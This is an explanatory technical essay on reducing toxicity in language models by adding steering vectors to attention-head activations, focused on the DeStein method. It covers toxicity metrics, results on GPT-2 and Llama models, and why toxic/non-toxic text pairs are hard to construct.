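# Separating toxicity from general capabilities by arithmetic on model representations, and why the separation is only indirect

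## Activations, directions and the measurement of toxicity

Language models such as GPT-2 and Llama learn to continue text by training on huge collections of writing, mostly from the web. Some of that writing contains insults, threats, slurs and profanity, and the models produce similar text, sometimes after an inoffensive prompt. Detoxification means reducing this behaviour. Developers have retrained models on cleaner text or altered the choice of the next word. A newer approach leaves the trained model unchanged and edits the numbers it computes internally while generating text.

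The edit uses simple arithmetic on the model's internal numbers. Researchers run the model on toxic text and on matching non-toxic text, subtract one set of numbers from the other, and add the difference back in whenever the model writes. In *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) present a method of this kind and acknowledge that it separates toxicity from the model's general capabilities only indirectly, and that in theory the separation may never be complete. To judge these limitations, readers need some idea of what the numbers are and how researchers measure toxicity and capability.

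### How text becomes activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one: a list of d numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put d in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them:

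x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is a token's vector after layer l. The layer's attention block computes a(l) from x(l−1), and its feed-forward block computes m(l) from x(l−1) + a(l). Each of these vectors is an activation, a list of numbers that the model computes at one internal point while processing text. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same additive equation for today's models.

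The feed-forward block handles one token position at a time. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each unit in the block responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds a stored vector in proportion to the match. The attention block moves information between positions, using several attention heads that run in parallel. For the current token, each head computes a weight for every token up to that point and outputs the weighted sum of their transformed vectors. In "The surgeon said that she", one head might carry information from "surgeon" to "she".

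A head's activation is short, often 64 or 128 numbers. The layer joins the heads' outputs h₁, h₂, … end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results, a(l) = W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … Adding a vector z to the output of head i therefore adds the fixed vector Wᵢz to the token's running total. This is the same kind of operation as editing the whole layer, except that it can change the total only in directions that the head's slice can produce.

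Adding a vector to an activation means replacing x with x + αv, where v is the vector and α sets the strength. At the very top of the network, leaving aside a rescaling step, this shifts the score of each token by a fixed amount that depends on v and not on the text. At lower layers, the effect can't be predicted this way. The added v stays in the running total, but every later layer computes its contribution from a changed input, through nonlinear functions. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, concludes that nobody should cite the additive equation as a reason to expect steering to work. Steering often does work, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

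### Concepts as directions

The idea behind the subtraction is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors inside a small recurrent network and found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was very close to "queen". To answer "a is to b as c is to what?" they computed b − a + c and chose the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result. Their best vectors got almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogies right. Guessing would get a small fraction of one percent, so the regularity is real, but the method is less reliable than the "king" and "queen" example suggests.

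The general form of this idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, state it informally as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a representation space. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the usual method for finding such a direction, which is to subtract the representations of paired inputs that differ in a single concept. If "men" minus "women" points the same way as "king" minus "queen", that shared direction represents gender. A toxicity direction would be found the same way, by subtracting the representation of a polite version of a text from that of a rude version.

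*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version is false, since researchers have found counterexamples such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a concept that failed the test is not one of the features the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues want each claim to be about one model, one location in it, one concept and one set of texts. They also note that the main theoretical results apply only to the last layer, while steering for sentiment and detoxification works best in the middle layers.

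Researchers typically use a linear probe to check whether a concept has a direction. They collect activations h from texts with known labels, such as toxic and non-toxic, and train a classifier sigmoid(w·h), which multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on texts it has not seen, a weighted sum of the activations can recover the label. This does not show that the model uses that information when it writes, which researchers can only test by changing the activations and observing the output.

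A probe's accuracy also depends heavily on how the researcher labels the data. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white were 62–75% accurate, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. The same caution applies to toxicity probes, because their labels depend on a classifier's own criteria for what counts as toxic.

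### Putting a number on toxicity

Most of the figures in this field go back to Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from a corpus of English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half serves as a prompt. The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and a classifier scores every one from 0 to 1. Two summary figures follow:

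- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

For GPT-2, toxic prompts gave an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 and a toxicity probability of 0.88. Non-toxic prompts still gave 0.51 and 0.48, so about half of them led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples. Both measures reflect the worst continuation rather than a typical one, and both rise with the number of samples. With no prompt at all, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100, so results from different set-ups are not comparable. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) draw three continuations per prompt with little randomness, and their maximum toxicity is a different quantity from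 the one Gehman and colleagues reported.

The scores come from Perspective, a free online classifier run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues checked it against their own judgement and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88% to support the 0.5 threshold, but the 80% is the relevant figure because detoxification papers score machine-written text.

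Researchers disagree about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reply that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half not, which no real collection of text resembles. If the scores were exactly right for such a set, and were applied to similar comments of which one in twenty is toxic, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.9 would mean roughly a one-in-three chance of toxicity. Researchers can still use the scores to rank a model before and after treatment, but they can't safely assume that a text scoring 0.5 is more likely toxic than not.

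Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and listed many kinds of error in its scores. The classifier scores a short text without information about the speaker, target or conversation. It misses hatred that depends on background knowledge, and it over-flags reclaimed slurs and African-American English. An early version marked "I am a gay man" as toxic. In one comparison, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. So a method can lower its toxicity score by avoiding certain words without removing the hostility, or by avoiding certain people's way of talking.

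Perspective's scoring has also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers, and when researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Careful researchers now rescore every competing method themselves, as Saglam and Kalogerias did. Hartmann and colleagues also object that it is circular to use Perspective both to label the examples a detoxification method learns from and to grade the result, as DeStein does.

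Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. This preserves a record of past results but cannot be used to score new text.

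The most common open replacement for Perspective is Detoxify, a set of classifiers. Anyone can download and run them, so results are repeatable in principle, but Unitary warns in the model card for *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one of the set, that the copies on Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify library. Detoxify also relies on nearly the same definition of toxicity as Perspective, because Unitary trained it on comments from three Jigsaw competitions whose annotators worked from that definition. Unitary adds in the card that the classifiers will probably label swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, even in self-deprecating jokes.

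### General capabilities and the trouble with separating them

"General capabilities" means a model's ability to write fluently, answer questions, reason and follow instructions, which it should keep after detoxification. Researchers measure this through a few proxies, most commonly perplexity. To compute it, a second language model, in DeStein's case a slightly larger one from the same family, assigns a probability to each token of the output. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. A value of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers treat lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text.

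Repetitive text can score very well on perplexity, so papers also report diversity, usually as the share of words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences in the output that are distinct. To test knowledge and reasoning, Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from the sciences to the humanities, on which random guessing scores 25%.

None of these cleanly measures everything except toxicity. The model used to compute perplexity was also trained on web text, so after a hostile prompt it may well assign a higher probability to an obscenity than to a courteous reply. A detoxified model can then score worse on fluency because of the change its developers wanted. A model could also lose the ability to tell when a remark is insulting, and its MMLU score would probably drop very little.

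More fundamentally, toxicity is not a separate skill. Writing an effective insult takes grammar, some knowledge of the person and a sense of what will hurt in the setting, and so does writing a good letter of condolence. Recognising an insult takes many of the same abilities, and a model that can't do it is no use for moderating comments or warning someone that their email sounds contemptuous. It is therefore unclear whether recognising insults should count as part of toxicity or as a general capability. Developers have used Perspective to decide what counts as toxic, removing the text it flagged before training. According to Hartmann and colleagues, such filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African-American English and LGBTQ writing and leaves models worse at understanding the people who write it.

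Researchers also use "separation" for several different results, and achieving one does not guarantee the others. A method can make a model write less toxic text even if nobody knows where its activations encode toxicity. Finding the direction that encodes toxicity does not by itself change what the model writes. Erasure is stricter, because it requires that no probe of a given kind can still recover toxicity from the activations. Even a perfect erasure may damage the model's other abilities.

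## Computing a detoxification vector: the DeStein method

DeStein changes the text a model generates by adding a fixed vector to each attention head's output. Li and colleagues compute these vectors in advance from a few dozen pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. The method dates from 2024, and most of its parts come from work published in 2023.

### Forerunners in activation steering

Working on single attention heads comes from research on truthfulness. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues, who are not the DeStein team, trained one linear probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' activations in a "truthful" direction while the model generated text. One direction they tried runs from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. The method raised the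 truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a benchmark of common misconceptions.

Contrastive activation addition applies the same kind of subtraction to the whole residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. An earlier method took the difference between the activations for just two prompts and added it at the first token. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise in the vector, and adds the vector at every position after the prompt.

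The most similar earlier method is Self-Detoxify, which also targets toxicity. It relies on models writing more toxic text after a prefix such as "The following text is harmful:". For every new token, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (*Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, 2023) run the model on the prompt with a negative prefix and with a positive one, and subtract the second set of attention head outputs from the first. They then run the model on the plain prompt and shift each head's output in the direction opposite to this difference. The shift is larger in heads where the difference is large, and in heads whose current output resembles the one produced by the negative prefix. The correction adapts to the context, but each token needs two passes through the model. Li and colleagues do the subtraction beforehand and reuse the result for every prompt.

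### Building the pairs

The procedure starts with toxic text from the model itself. Li and colleagues had GPT2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, write 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens with no prompt. They scored the texts with Perspective and kept the 500 most toxic. Larger models wrote too little toxic text unprompted, so the team prompted them with 1,000 toxic sentences from ParaDetox, an existing collection of toxic sentences with polite rewrites. The "self-induced" toxicity of those models therefore came partly from ParaDetox.

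The researchers then had GPT-4 rewrite each toxic text, with instructions to keep the meaning and write "in a non-toxic, respectful, and positive manner", which goes beyond removing the toxicity. Next, they discarded pairs in which the original and the rewrite differed a lot in likelihood, the probability that a language model gives to a text. Such pairs may differ in fluency or coherence as well as in toxicity.

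Finally, they put a toxic cue before the toxic half of each pair and a non-toxic cue before the rewrite, in the style of Leong and colleagues' prefixes. They found that this made the vectors more effective, though they give no figures. Part of the measured difference therefore comes from the cues rather than the texts.

From the remaining pairs they drew n at random, 20 for GPT2-large and 40 for the larger models. They ran the model on both halves of each pair and recorded every head's activation h. The detoxification vector for a head is the mean difference

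z = (1/n) Σ [h(non-toxic text i) − h(toxic text i)]

Averaging helps because features that vary at random from pair to pair, such as the topic, tend to cancel. Anything that all the pairs share stays in z, whether or not it relates to toxicity. GPT2-large has 36 layers of 20 heads with 64 numbers each, so the full set of vectors has 46,080 numbers and takes up 180 kilobytes. The set for LLaMA2-13B takes up 800 kilobytes. Toxicity and perplexity were both slightly worse with 60 pairs than with 20.

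### Adding the vector, and why the probes come in

The simplest version of the edit replaces each head's activation h with h + a_contr × z, where a_contr sets the strength. At a strength of 1, the edit would move the average toxic activation exactly onto the average non-toxic one if nothing else in the network changed. Li and colleagues used 0.38 for GPT2-large and 0.3 for the larger models. Each edit therefore covers only part of that distance, but DeStein edits every layer, so later layers receive inputs that earlier edits have already changed.

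A single strength for all heads has an obvious weakness. The difference between two averages is only informative if toxic and non-toxic activations form distinct groups, and in many heads they don't. Li and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe on each head's activations, using four fifths of the steering pairs for training and the rest for validation. In GPT2-large, the sixth head of layer 23 separated the two kinds of text well, while the probe for the seventh head of layer 12 did little better than guessing. The validation accuracy, a_probe, becomes a weight:

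h → h + a_probe × a_contr × z

If a head's probe is 95% accurate, DeStein multiplies that head's vector by 0.95 × 0.38 ≈ 0.36. This scaling is meant to make the largest changes in the heads where toxicity is easiest to detect and smaller changes in the others.

The weighting distinguishes only weakly between heads. A probe that picks at random between two equally common labels is right half the time, so a head with no usable information about toxicity still gets a weight of about 0.5, and the best head gets at most about twice that. When Li and colleagues replaced the weights with one coefficient for all heads, expected maximum toxicity went from 0.203 to 0.207 and perplexity from 39.41 to 39.43, which are negligible differences on the 100 prompts they used for this test. One likely reason is that z is already close to zero where the two averages nearly coincide, so those heads have little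 influence even without the weights.

Probe accuracy partly indicates which heads matter. Editing only the half of the heads with the most accurate probes gave a toxicity of 0.262. Editing only the other half gave 0.315, at slightly lower perplexity. But 0.315 is still far below the untreated model's score of about 0.56, so editing the heads with less accurate probes also reduces toxicity substantially.

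In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues gave the weight as 1 + a_probe, which makes the edit two to three times as large as the final formula does. Both versions report the same strength setting and the same results to three decimal places, so at least one of the formulas probably does not describe the code that produced the results.

### Results on GPT2-large

The main test used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. Li and colleagues compared DeStein with Self-Detoxify and five other methods. DAPT continues the model's training on non-toxic web text. DisCup trains a short control prompt with the help of a classifier. GeDi and DExperts leave the model unchanged and adjust its next-token probabilities using additional language models. Goodtriever does the same using a searchable store of labelled comments.

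| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT2-large | 0.557 | 0.567 | 27.3 |
| DAPT | 0.378 | 0.261 | 46.9 |
| DisCup | 0.300 | 0.208 | 51.9 |
| GeDi | 0.416 | 0.314 | 67.6 |
| Goodtriever | 0.314 | 0.171 | 44.9 |
| DExperts | 0.270 | 0.089 | 74.4 |
| Self-Detoxify | 0.360 | 0.235 | 40.7 |
| DeStein | 0.203 | 0.061 | 37.8 |

DeStein had the lowest toxicity and the smallest rise in perplexity of all the methods, and the diversity of its output barely changed. Generation with DeStein took 14% longer than with the untreated model, compared with 73% longer for Self-Detoxify and 246% longer for DExperts, which runs three models at once.

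The researchers also had GPT-4 and Gemini compare continuations of 100 prompts. GPT-4 chose DeStein over DExperts 79% of the time, and Gemini did so 63% of the time. I would not put much weight on the GPT-4 figure, because GPT-4 also wrote the polite texts that the vector points towards. The judging template also places DeStein's text first, and the order of the texts can bias language models used as judges.

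DeStein raised perplexity by 39% on toxic prompts and by the same 39% on non-toxic ones, where there was much less to correct. Li and colleagues call this undesirable and attribute it to the method treating every prompt alike. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), contrastive activation addition has the same weakness because it adds the same vector however much of the target behaviour is already present, so the strength setting alone doesn't determine how the model behaves. Li and colleagues suggest running DeStein alongside a toxicity classifier, presumably so that the edit applies only where it is needed.

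### Larger models and the exam score

The DeStein paper then tests the method on five larger models, all released between 2019 and 2023 and much less capable than current ones. Each table cell gives the value before and after applying the method.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.560 → 0.322 | 0.590 → 0.160 | 18.1 → 25.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.539 → 0.296 | 0.550 → 0.170 | 17.7 → 29.2 |
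| OPT-6.7B | 0.622 → 0.437 | 0.661 → 0.382 | 16.1 → 33.3 |
| MPT-7B | 0.506 → 0.291 | 0.500 → 0.157 | 14.0 → 17.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.543 → 0.353 | 0.560 → 0.190 | 17.0 → 20.3 |

DeStein's gains varied across models. The results were worst on OPT-6.7B, where perplexity doubled and 66% of toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. Self-Detoxify transferred much less well to other models. On LLaMA2-7B, it reduced toxicity only to 0.413 and raised perplexity to 84, though it was developed for GPT-2 and Li and colleagues adjusted its settings only slightly.

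Li and colleagues also measured LLaMA2-13B's accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. With DeStein, it fell from 55.7% to 53.0%, with the largest drop in the social sciences (63.4% to 59.8%). They conclude that the method maintains the model's task-solving abilities, which is generous given that the model lost about 9% of its margin over random guessing. A version of DAPT that trains a small set of added weights also scored 53.0% but reduced toxicity much less, to 0.473, so on this evidence DeStein has the better trade-off.

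### Where to add the vector, and how strongly

Editing the attention heads rather than the feed-forward blocks mattered far more than how the heads were weighted. On the 100-prompt test set, DeStein scored 0.203 for toxicity and 39.4 for perplexity. When the researchers edited the feed-forward blocks instead, toxicity was 0.404 and perplexity 148. Editing both gave 0.249 and 59.8. In the first version of the paper, they suggest that an edit to attention should do less damage because feed-forward blocks hold much of the model's knowledge, while attention moves information around. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because they report only one setting for each position, and a strength that suits the heads may be wrong for the feed-forward blocks.

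As expected, increasing the strength reduces both toxicity and fluency. At a strength of 0.1, toxicity was 0.426 and perplexity was 27.0; at 0.3, they were 0.270 and 32.1; and at 0.6, they were 0.107 and 66.4. Fluency collapses beyond a setting that Li and colleagues label point A. They argue that this hardly matters because toxicity has by then dropped to 0.030, too low for people to notice. But fluency declines well before point A, with perplexity more than doubling between 0.1 and 0.6.

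An outside test supports DeStein's detoxification result more than its fluency result. Saglam and Kalogerias ran DeStein with its default settings on GPT2-large, using 1,199 especially provocative prompts. Average maximum toxicity over three continuations fell from 0.591 to 0.116, a bigger reduction than DExperts, GeDi or Self-Detoxify achieved. But perplexity rose from 4.13 to 8.72, higher than with any of those three methods. RAD, which uses a reward model to adjust next-token probabilities, reduced toxicity to 0.134 with a perplexity of 7.21.

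An independent evaluation of DeStein also used BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts of which only 1.4% drew a toxic continuation from the untreated model. DeStein still raised perplexity by half, from 4.80 to 7.22. Li and colleagues had noticed the same side effect on harmless prompts in their own data.

### What researchers compare against in 2026

Saglam and Kalogerias still include DeStein, which is unusual in recent work, but they ran it only on GPT-2. Most other recent work compares against the methods that preceded DeStein. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses inference-time intervention as its baseline and chooses heads by a causal criterion instead of probe accuracy. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) and *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) both include inference-time intervention and contrastive activation addition among their detoxification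 baselines.

Linear-AcT, a newer baseline, learns a linear map for each activation instead of adding a constant. The map stretches and shifts the activations to match their distribution on desirable text, so the size of the edit depends on the input. In a comparison on a range of behaviours in *First-Order Steering* (2026), Linear-AcT was the best of the five older methods, with 30.3% adherence to the target behaviour against 46.4% for the paper's new method. Unlike DeStein, which edits every layer, the comparison steered at only one, because the older methods degrade the output when applied at too many layers at once.

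None of these baselines works reliably everywhere. *LinEAS* (2025), which trains the maps for all layers together, reports that inference-time intervention and Linear-AcT left two models slightly more toxic than before when applied at an unsuitable type of layer. Other methods don't add anything to the representations. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), for example, removes a small group of toxic directions, which take up less than half a percent of the dimensions in the models tested.

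### The limitations as separate claims

Li and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of the approach frankly but briefly. They call direct subtraction "an approximation at best" when describing the method. In a closing paragraph, they concede that the separation is indirect and may in theory never be complete, and that ideal parallel pairs are hard to construct. They recommend work on causal reasoning, knowledge guidance and meta-learning.

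The separation is indirect because no step in computing z checks whether adding it makes the output less toxic. The vector comes from a contrast between example texts, and the researchers measure its effect afterwards. Saglam and Kalogerias also criticize such directions for not being explicitly tied to the toxicity objective. Their own method adjusts the numerical representation of each prompt according to the measured toxicity of the continuations. But it also raised perplexity on the provocative prompts from 4.13 to 5.53, so a more direct method can still change more than toxicity.

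In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues called complete separation unattainable because features in a high-dimensional space tend to be almost, but not exactly, orthogonal, so a push along one also moves the model a little along others. The final version drops the word "unattainable" and this explanation, and keeps only the milder reference to theoretical challenges. Neither version contains a proof or an experiment on the question.

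The limitations paragraph, together with the paper's conclusion that abilities survive, contains at least five claims. They need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false:

- Researchers cannot easily build pairs of texts that differ in toxicity and in nothing else.
- The mean difference only approximates the direction in which the model encodes toxicity, and may include other things.
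- No method can completely separate toxicity from everything else in the activations, however good the pairs are.
- Adding the vector leaves general capabilities largely intact.
- Causal reasoning, knowledge guidance or meta-learning would separate toxicity from general capabilities better than subtraction does. Li and colleagues name these three approaches without describing how any of them would work.

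## Parallel pairs and why they are hard to build

A detoxification vector depends on the pairs of texts used to build it. Li and colleagues want the two texts in each pair to differ only in toxicity, and they acknowledge that such pairs are hard to construct. Many toxic texts have no non-toxic counterpart that meets this requirement, and when people or language models rewrite the rest, they usually change more than the toxicity.

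### The ideal pair

Wang and colleagues express the requirement in the language of causal inference. Take a non-toxic sentence x⁻. Its ideal partner x⁺ is the sentence that would have resulted if toxicity had been present and all other factors had stayed the same:

x⁺ = x⁻ with toxicity set to "true"

A person wrote one version of the sentence in each parallel pair, and a researcher has to invent the other, which is a counterfactual that nobody can observe. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with reward models, which score a language model's answers, and compares it to the fundamental problem of causal inference, that we see only one of the two outcomes.

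The definition also assumes that toxicity can vary while everything else stays the same. It is plausible that removing a swear word from a complaint about the weather changes only its toxicity. But respect, warmth and formality tend to rise when toxicity falls, so it is less clear that they can be held fixed. A researcher has to decide whether a lack of respect is part of toxicity or a separate property, so two reasonable people could build different "ideal" pairs from the same sentence.

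### What averaging removes

Since real pairs are imperfect, it matters what happens to the imperfections when researchers average over many pairs. Write the activation difference for pair i, non-toxic minus toxic, as

dᵢ = t + s + eᵢ

Here t is the change due to toxicity, s is any side-effect that all the pairs share, and eᵢ is noise that varies from pair to pair and averages out to zero. The mean over n pairs is

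z = t + s + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

If the pairs are independent, the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The side-effect s doesn't shrink at all.

Suppose that three directions in an attention head represent toxicity, politeness and topic. Each of 20 rewrites shifts toxicity by −2 and politeness by +1, and shifts topic at random by about 1 in either direction. Averaging reduces the topic noise to about 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, and using 500 pairs would reduce it to about 0.04, but the politeness shift would remain 1 in both cases. Even without noise, z would point about 27 degrees away from the pure toxicity direction. Steering a model with z to reduce toxicity would also make it more polite, even when there was no toxicity to remove.

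Noise matters more in a real head than in this example. A GPT2-large head has 64 numbers. If 62 of them carried independent noise of size 1, the noise left after 20 pairs would have a total length of 0.22 × √62 ≈ 1.8, almost as long as the toxicity part.

Shuffling the non-toxic texts so that each one was paired with the wrong toxic text would not change z, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) defines a steering vector as this difference of averages. Matched pairs still help because they make the two sets cover the same topics in the same proportions. If the toxic texts came from football forums and the non-toxic ones from recipe sites, football would become part of s.

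### Human rewrites

*ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) is the largest collection of human-written pairs in English. The researchers took 21,000 short toxic sentences, a third each from Jigsaw's comment data, Reddit and Twitter, and asked crowd workers to remove the offence but keep the meaning. Other workers judged whether the two versions matched in meaning and whether the new one still contained offence or swearing. The researchers paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks. They got acceptable rewrites of 12,610 sentences for about $812.

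The best of these pairs come close to the ideal. One worker changed only "moron" to "person" in "so why would anyone believe this moron?" Workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, though nobody had told them to keep their edits small.

The workers also made changes that nobody had asked for. The average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.4. Workers fixed typos, capitals and punctuation, and replaced colloquial phrases with more formal ones. Some swapped neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" for euphemisms, apparently because they thought any sensitive subject was inappropriate. All of these changes belong in s. A vector computed from such pairs could push a model towards short, tidy, formal sentences, and perhaps away from talking about death.

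Logacheva and colleagues also suspect a subtler difference in vocabulary and syntax. The toxic half of each pair is an original internet post, while the non-toxic half is a kind of translation of it, and translated text tends to differ from original writing in these ways. They did not test this hypothesis.

Experts can write the paraphrases instead of crowd workers. *GPT-DETOX* (2024) describes APPDIA, a set of nearly 2,000 offensive Reddit comments that sociolinguists paraphrased. Experts may overcorrect less, but the inoffensive half of each pair is still a rewrite.

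### Texts with no non-toxic counterpart

About 40% of the ParaDetox sentences never received an acceptable rewrite. Some were meaningless or not toxic to begin with, and some rewrites failed the checks. Others could not be rewritten. The researchers had expected this and gave workers an "I can't rewrite the text" button, with "Removing the offense will change the meaning" as one of the reasons. Their example is "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" The main point of the sentence is the insult, so a rewrite either keeps the insult or changes the meaning.

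*DetoxLLM* (2024) treats these rejected sentences as a separate category. It runs them through a detoxification model anyway and trains a classifier to tell the resulting pairs from genuine paraphrases, with 79% accuracy. The classifier is useful for warning users that a rewrite has changed the meaning. A similar check could remove bad steering pairs, but the remaining sample would be even more dominated by toxicity that is easy to delete.

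The sample is already skewed that way. Workers produced acceptable rewrites for 71% of the Reddit sentences but only 44% of the Jigsaw sentences. More than a fifth of the edits in the Reddit and Twitter data deleted or replaced a common swear word, compared with about 3% in the Jigsaw data.

The same pattern shows up in other languages. Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko (*MultiParaDetox*, 2024) used the ParaDetox procedure for Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. They filtered out 65% of the Russian inputs and 54% of the Spanish ones as impossible to detoxify, but only 20% of the Ukrainian ones. The Ukrainian sentences came from searching tweets for obscene words, while many of the Spanish ones came from a hate speech dataset. They describe the task as paraphrasing from rude to neutral style, and left out implicit toxicity because it can hardly be paraphrased without changing its meaning. *Multilingual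 and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) later extended the work to German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese. It also covers only vulgar or profane language and excludes deep insults and hatred towards groups.

Parallel pairs are hard to build for implicit hate, because the claim itself is toxic. The sentence "People like that never stay in a job for long", written about an ethnic group, has no rude word to remove. A more polite version that keeps the claim is still hateful. Removing the claim changes what the sentence is about, so the pair would differ in opinion as well as toxicity.

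Quoted and reclaimed slurs cause a different problem, because the original text may not be toxic. A news report may quote a slur that an attacker shouted, and a gay writer may use a slur for himself with affection. If a classifier labels such a text toxic, the rewrite removes the slur and often also the reported information or the mention of the writer's identity. The activation difference is then labeled as toxicity but captures the mention of a group.

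Dialect can have the same effect. DeStein's toxic texts are selected with Perspective, which over-flags African-American English. If Perspective wrongly flags a text in dialect and GPT-4 rewrites it in standard English, the pair measures a difference in dialect. One such pair among 20 contributes a twentieth of its difference to z. Several would add up because their differences point the same way, and so would a general tendency in the rewrites to replace colloquial language with formal language.

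The pairs that researchers can build most easily contain a lot of profanity but little subtle contempt. A vector made from them may do little to reduce politely worded hostility, even if toxicity scores fall a good deal.

### Machine rewrites

Language models are cheaper than crowd workers, but the instructions given to them can add the same unwanted change to every pair. Li and colleagues, for instance, asked GPT-4 for "respectful, and positive" text. If the original is "That idiot of a referee cost us the game", the smallest edit that removes the insult is "That referee cost us the game". A respectful and positive version might be "The referee had a difficult job, and we will do better next time", which drops the accusation and adds sympathy and optimism. If GPT-4 follows the instruction every time, these changes are in every pair and averaging can't remove them.

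A more careful instruction would help, but probably not enough. Reber and colleagues told a model to change the sentiment of a text "and change *nothing* else". They found that rewrites also altered tone, length and grammar, and that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos. To measure these unintended changes, they had texts rewritten to the opposite sentiment and then back. The reward model's scores for the texts did not return to their original distribution, as they should have if only sentiment had changed.

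To correct for this, Reber and colleagues rewrite the text, rewrite the result, and compare the two rewrites. Both have corrected typos, so the effect of typo correction cancels. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute.

Researchers could apply the idea to detoxification vectors by asking GPT-4 to make each polite rewrite toxic again and subtracting the activations of the two machine-written texts. This would largely cancel GPT-4's tidy style but not the politeness and positivity, because the second rewrite removes those as it restores the toxicity. The assumption that errors are the same in both directions is also doubtful here, since a model imitating an angry commenter may well put the typos back in. Finally, the toxic text in each pair would no longer be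 the steered model's own writing, and DeStein's tests suggest that this matters.

DeStein relies instead on its likelihood filter, which can catch a pair in which one half is garbled and the other is clean prose. The filter can't detect politeness, because courteous phrases are common and a courteous rewrite can be just as likely as the insult it replaces. Because likelihood is a single number, two unwanted changes can also offset each other. For example, better grammar raises it and rarer words lower it. The filter also checks each pair separately, so it misses a small shift in the same direction across all 20 surviving pairs, and that shift stays in the average.

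Wang and colleagues had a language model write both halves of each pair in their collection, PARATOX (not to be confused with ParaDetox). They started with 6,514 sentences from ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about social groups, and 14,200 from Implicit Hate, a set of human-written posts. For each sentence, Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, wrote one toxic and one non-toxic paraphrase. The team had first tried two Llama models, but these often refused to write toxic text.

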